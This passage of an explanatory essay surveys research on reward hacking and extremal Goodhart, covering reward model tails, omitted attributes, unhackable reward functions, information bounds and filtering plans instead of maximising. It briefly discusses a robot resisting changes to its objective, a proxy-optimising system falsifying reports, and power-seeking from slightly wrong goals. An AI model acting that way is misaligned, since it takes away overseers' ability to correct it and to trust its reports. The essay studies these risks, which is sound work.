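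Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate a language model's answers. The smaller model's rewards for 30,000 random strings of text roughly followed a bell curve, as did the larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The larger model's rewards for random strings were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues also searched for texts that the larger model would rate very highly, but found only modest gains. These results are encouraging, though they caution that real errors probably aren't independent of value, and that later reward models might have heavier tails.

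### Leaving something out

A system may also correctly score everything it considers but leave out something that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Its example is a website that recommends content. The designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The model represents limited resources by capping the sum of the squares of these four attributes at 100.

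Suppose the robot's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Both start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7, so the total of all four is 16. The robot raises the first pair by lowering the second. The total rises to 20 when all four reach 5. If the robot continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the total falls to 14.1, lower than at the start.

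The general theorem allows the loss to be as large as you like. Its conditions are:

- People's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The limit on resources is also continuous, and more of any attribute uses up more of what is available.
- The robot's objective is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes, but leaves out at least one.
- For every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set.
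- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The fourth condition roughly means that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. It holds, for example, if utility and the resource limit are each a sum with one term per attribute, each further gain in an attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses, and the resources needed for a further gain never fall towards zero. Under these conditions, a robot that keeps raising its objective as far as it can go will eventually push utility below any level you name. If the fourth condition fails, some incomplete objective and some way of pursuing it will avoid this.

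The theorem implies that a perfect match on revenue and engagement doesn't compensate for having no concept of well-being. But the harm comes from moving resources out of the omitted attributes, so if the robot can hold those attributes constant, every gain on its objective is a real gain.

### When two objectives never conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is completely safe to replace one objective with another. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and *J*(π) is the total reward that a policy π can expect. Two reward functions are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

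*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable if a change can count as an improvement under one but make things worse under the other. If no such change exists, the functions are unhackable.

The theorem covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, where every state can be reached and rewards depend only on the current step. It assumes that the policies under consideration include an open set, which roughly means that some policy stays in the set under any slight change to its probabilities. It also assumes that neither reward function is trivial, meaning that neither gives all these policies the same total reward. Under these conditions, two unhackable reward functions must rank all the policies identically.

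The earlier example of the patient shows why. On a scale where no recovery is 0 and a full recovery is 1, a partial recovery is worth 0.6 by human values and 0.3 by the model's. A policy that gives a 45 percent chance of a full recovery and otherwise none is worth 0.45 on both scales, so it ranks above a certain partial recovery by the model's values and below it by human values. Because policies can mix outcomes in any proportion, any such difference leaves room for a mixture that the two scales rank differently. The rankings always agree only if the two sets of totals differ just in their unit and their zero. The theorem therefore requires a metric match in how desirable policies are, with both scales running in the same direction.

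Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds when we consider only good policies, meaning all those within any fixed distance of the best. It also holds for the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

That result doesn't hold for a finite list of policies. Unless the policies all lead to the same behaviour, some non-trivial objective will be unhackable even though it doesn't rank them exactly as the original does. Sometimes such an objective can just leave out distinctions that the original makes, but this isn't always possible. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. An objective that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse combination above a better one. An objective that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning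 the other two rooms. An objective can also leave out small differences in value. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, an objective that counts each as 1 is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same objective wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it treats a tiny reversal the same as a disastrous one and because a hackable objective may never actually be hacked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. The substitute objective must correlate with the true one under some reference policy, and it counts as hackable only if the best policy for the substitute does worse on the true objective than the reference policy does. The paper proves that its repaired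 objectives can't be hacked in this sense. This definition tolerates an imperfect match as long as optimising the substitute does at least as well as the reference policy on the true objective.

### How much information a safe objective needs

A more recent argument for near-exactness relies on counting bits. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that judge only outcomes, pursued by an agent that fully understands its environment. They note that incompetence is fairly safe. An untrained robot that acts at random will fall over, while a highly capable one with a random goal might rearrange the world. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than some threshold between these two outcomes.

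Let *v* be the threshold and *w* be roughly how well the agent would do with a goal unrelated to ours. Let *p* be the best chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, of bringing about any one chosen outcome. To stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least

(1/*p*) · [*v* log₂(*v*/*w*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *w*))]

bits of information about what people want. The factor 1/*p* appears because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the objective must identify many safe alternatives.

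With *v* at 0.5, *w* at 0.01 and *p* at one in a million, the requirement is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes, which is easy to provide. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. They suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of them.

Their theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. But human values are related across outcomes, and we use concepts partly to apply what we learn from one case to others. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes that share a value, but still assumes that values in different groups are unrelated. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of groups an objective must cover could remain huge, and they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. Until that work is done, the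 theorem is a weak guide to an AI that has learned how human values relate to one another.

### Searching less hard

The same paper contains an argument for tolerating some error, a theorem called Goldilocks' Law. However small the limit on how much information an objective can contain, pursuing some objective within that limit with the right degree of restraint gives better results than acting with no information. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the best uninformed policies don't always turn out equally good.

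In the table of plans, limiting the search to about 100 plans works best, scoring 98 points out of a possible 100. If the odd plans were worth −1,000 instead of 0, the best limit would be about 30. But choosing the right limit requires knowing how common and how bad the odd plans are, and a developer who knew that much could probably correct the concept instead.

Watching the results may not help, because the collapse can be sudden. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward rose with the system's objective, then dropped sharply while the objective kept rising. In a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, optimising a flawed objective caused reward hacking in five of nine settings.

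It also matters how developers restrain optimisation. They often penalise a language model for straying too far from its behaviour before training on rewards. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can get as much reward as you like while staying as close as you like to its earlier behaviour, by very rarely producing an answer with an extremely high reward. Its answers may be no more useful than before.

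Revising the objective repeatedly is another kind of restraint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough, people can make steady gains by always telling it to optimise the attributes that matter most at the moment. In their example, revenue and engagement are the right targets until all four attributes reach 5, which is the best possible state. An objective therefore only has to be accurate near the current state of the world, as long as people can still replace it. A robot that resisted changes to its objective would remove this protection.

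### Missing parts and small distortions

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of value, so we can learn little from them about small distortions. Faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But networks trained to produce pictures of faces don't usually leave out the nose. If an AI learns values from data as these networks learn faces, we should expect small errors throughout instead of a whole missing component.

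Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that the relevant picture is the one a system rates as most face-like. Producing a typical face tests whether a network has learned what faces are usually like. But a system that maximises a value searches for the highest score, and may find something quite unlike the examples it learned from.

This reply is right about a system that maximises its concept directly, as the table of plans shows, but it isn't clear how to run the test. Carlsmith notes that image generators give sensible results when asked for the most cat-like image possible, while a direct search for whatever most excites a classifier may give something strange. Nobody knows what the same kind of search would find if it were run on a person, so a strange result doesn't establish that the classifier's concept is less human than ours.

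Some people who discuss natural abstractions have suggested that possible concepts are discrete, like whole numbers. If so, a concept close enough to ours would be identical to ours, and there would be no near copies that could diverge from it under strong optimisation. Natural latents give this some support, since an exact natural latent contains all the information that its observations share and no other information.

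A common objection is that many concepts have blurred edges, as there is no exact point on a stem at which a cutting stops being a rose. One answer is that a cluster of points can have a definite centre and spread even when it is unclear whether some points belong to it. But some human concepts seem to vary continuously. For example, Ann and Ben could each put the cut-off for cruelty anywhere on their scales.

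Even if concepts were discrete, the wrong concept nearest to ours might still agree with it in almost every case. For example, "what happened to the dog" and "what a reader of the police report would believe happened to the dog" are distinct concepts with little in between. They agree whenever the report is accurate, but a system that optimised for the second would have a reason to falsify reports.

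### A filter instead of a target

Carlsmith accepts that an AI trusted to optimise the whole future without correction would need values that were almost exactly right, but doesn't think we should build one. An AI that follows instructions safely instead needs its concepts for rejecting certain actions. Similarly, an honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest act available.

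The same flawed concept can lead to far fewer errors when a system uses it to filter plans than when the system maximises it. Suppose a system uses the flawed concept of kindness from the table only to reject plans that score below 50, then chooses among the rest for reasons unrelated to kindness. About one in 5,000 of the surviving plans is odd, so the system has a 0.02 percent chance of choosing one, however many plans it considers. When the system maximised the same concept over 100,000 plans, it was almost certain to choose an odd one.

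Carlsmith adds that an error in a concept behind safe conduct, such as honesty, is less likely to be catastrophic than an error in a long-term goal. Almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, so a slightly wrong goal can be as dangerous as a very wrong one. The most honest act may differ from the most "schmonest" one (a slightly wrong version of "honest"), but neither need involve taking over the world. Carlsmith knows of no comparable argument that slightly changing the concepts behind safe conduct would usually lead to disaster.

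The main difficulty is that the system's other reasons may be related to the flaw. If odd plans also make the most money, a system told to make money without being unkind will search them out, and any errors in its concept of kindness will matter again. Carlsmith calls this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour. The AI will also override a prohibition that has too little weight when the stakes are high, while too much weight may make the AI too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in AIs more intelligent than people.

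Yudkowsky's emphasis has changed as well. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that current methods aren't good enough to produce the near misses described in 2009. He expects an AI's values to be roughly right in training but to reach their maximum far from where its developers hoped. On that view, the greatest danger is a concept that fits every familiar case, like the one in the table.

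### People as a yardstick

People's concepts differ too, and nearly all of us would fail the strictest standards. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that if two people value policies even slightly differently, each person's objective is hackable by the standard of the other's. We still trust doctors and judges, so ordinary trust can't require a perfect match.

Human differences may not be safe under strong optimisation. Suppose one person wants the greatest total happiness and another the greatest average. They rank every policy identically while the population is fixed. But if they could choose the population, the first would prefer a trillion people with a happiness of 1 each to ten billion with 8 each, and the second would prefer the reverse.

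Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* argues that extremal Goodhart isn't limited to AIs. Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with repeating a perfect experience for ever, or living in a machine that simulates one, and by Yudkowsky's account, optimising strongly for their values would destroy almost everything of worth. The essay also quotes Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a route through the city but end on opposite sides of it. If every small difference were disastrous, you couldn't trust even yourself after a book slightly changed your mind.

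Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and expects that many people would do far better with the future than an AI that cared only about paperclips. A commenter in the discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?* similarly expects that a future built on other people's values might be horrifying but still better than paperclips. Yudkowsky replied that the horror might not last long, and that nobody's brain is equipped to judge an entire future. Neither side has any measurements. No person has ever been able to optimise the whole world, so the differences between people may be safe as much because our power is limited as because our concepts are similar.

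If human differences turn out to be tolerable, an AI whose concepts fell within the human range might be tolerable too. But average agreement can't show that an AI's concepts fall within that range. The model in the table agrees with people on 99.99 percent of plans, which is probably more than any two people would agree on, yet nobody values the plans it scores highest. A more useful test would take the outcomes a model scores highest after a long search and check whether any informed person would rate them nearly as highly.
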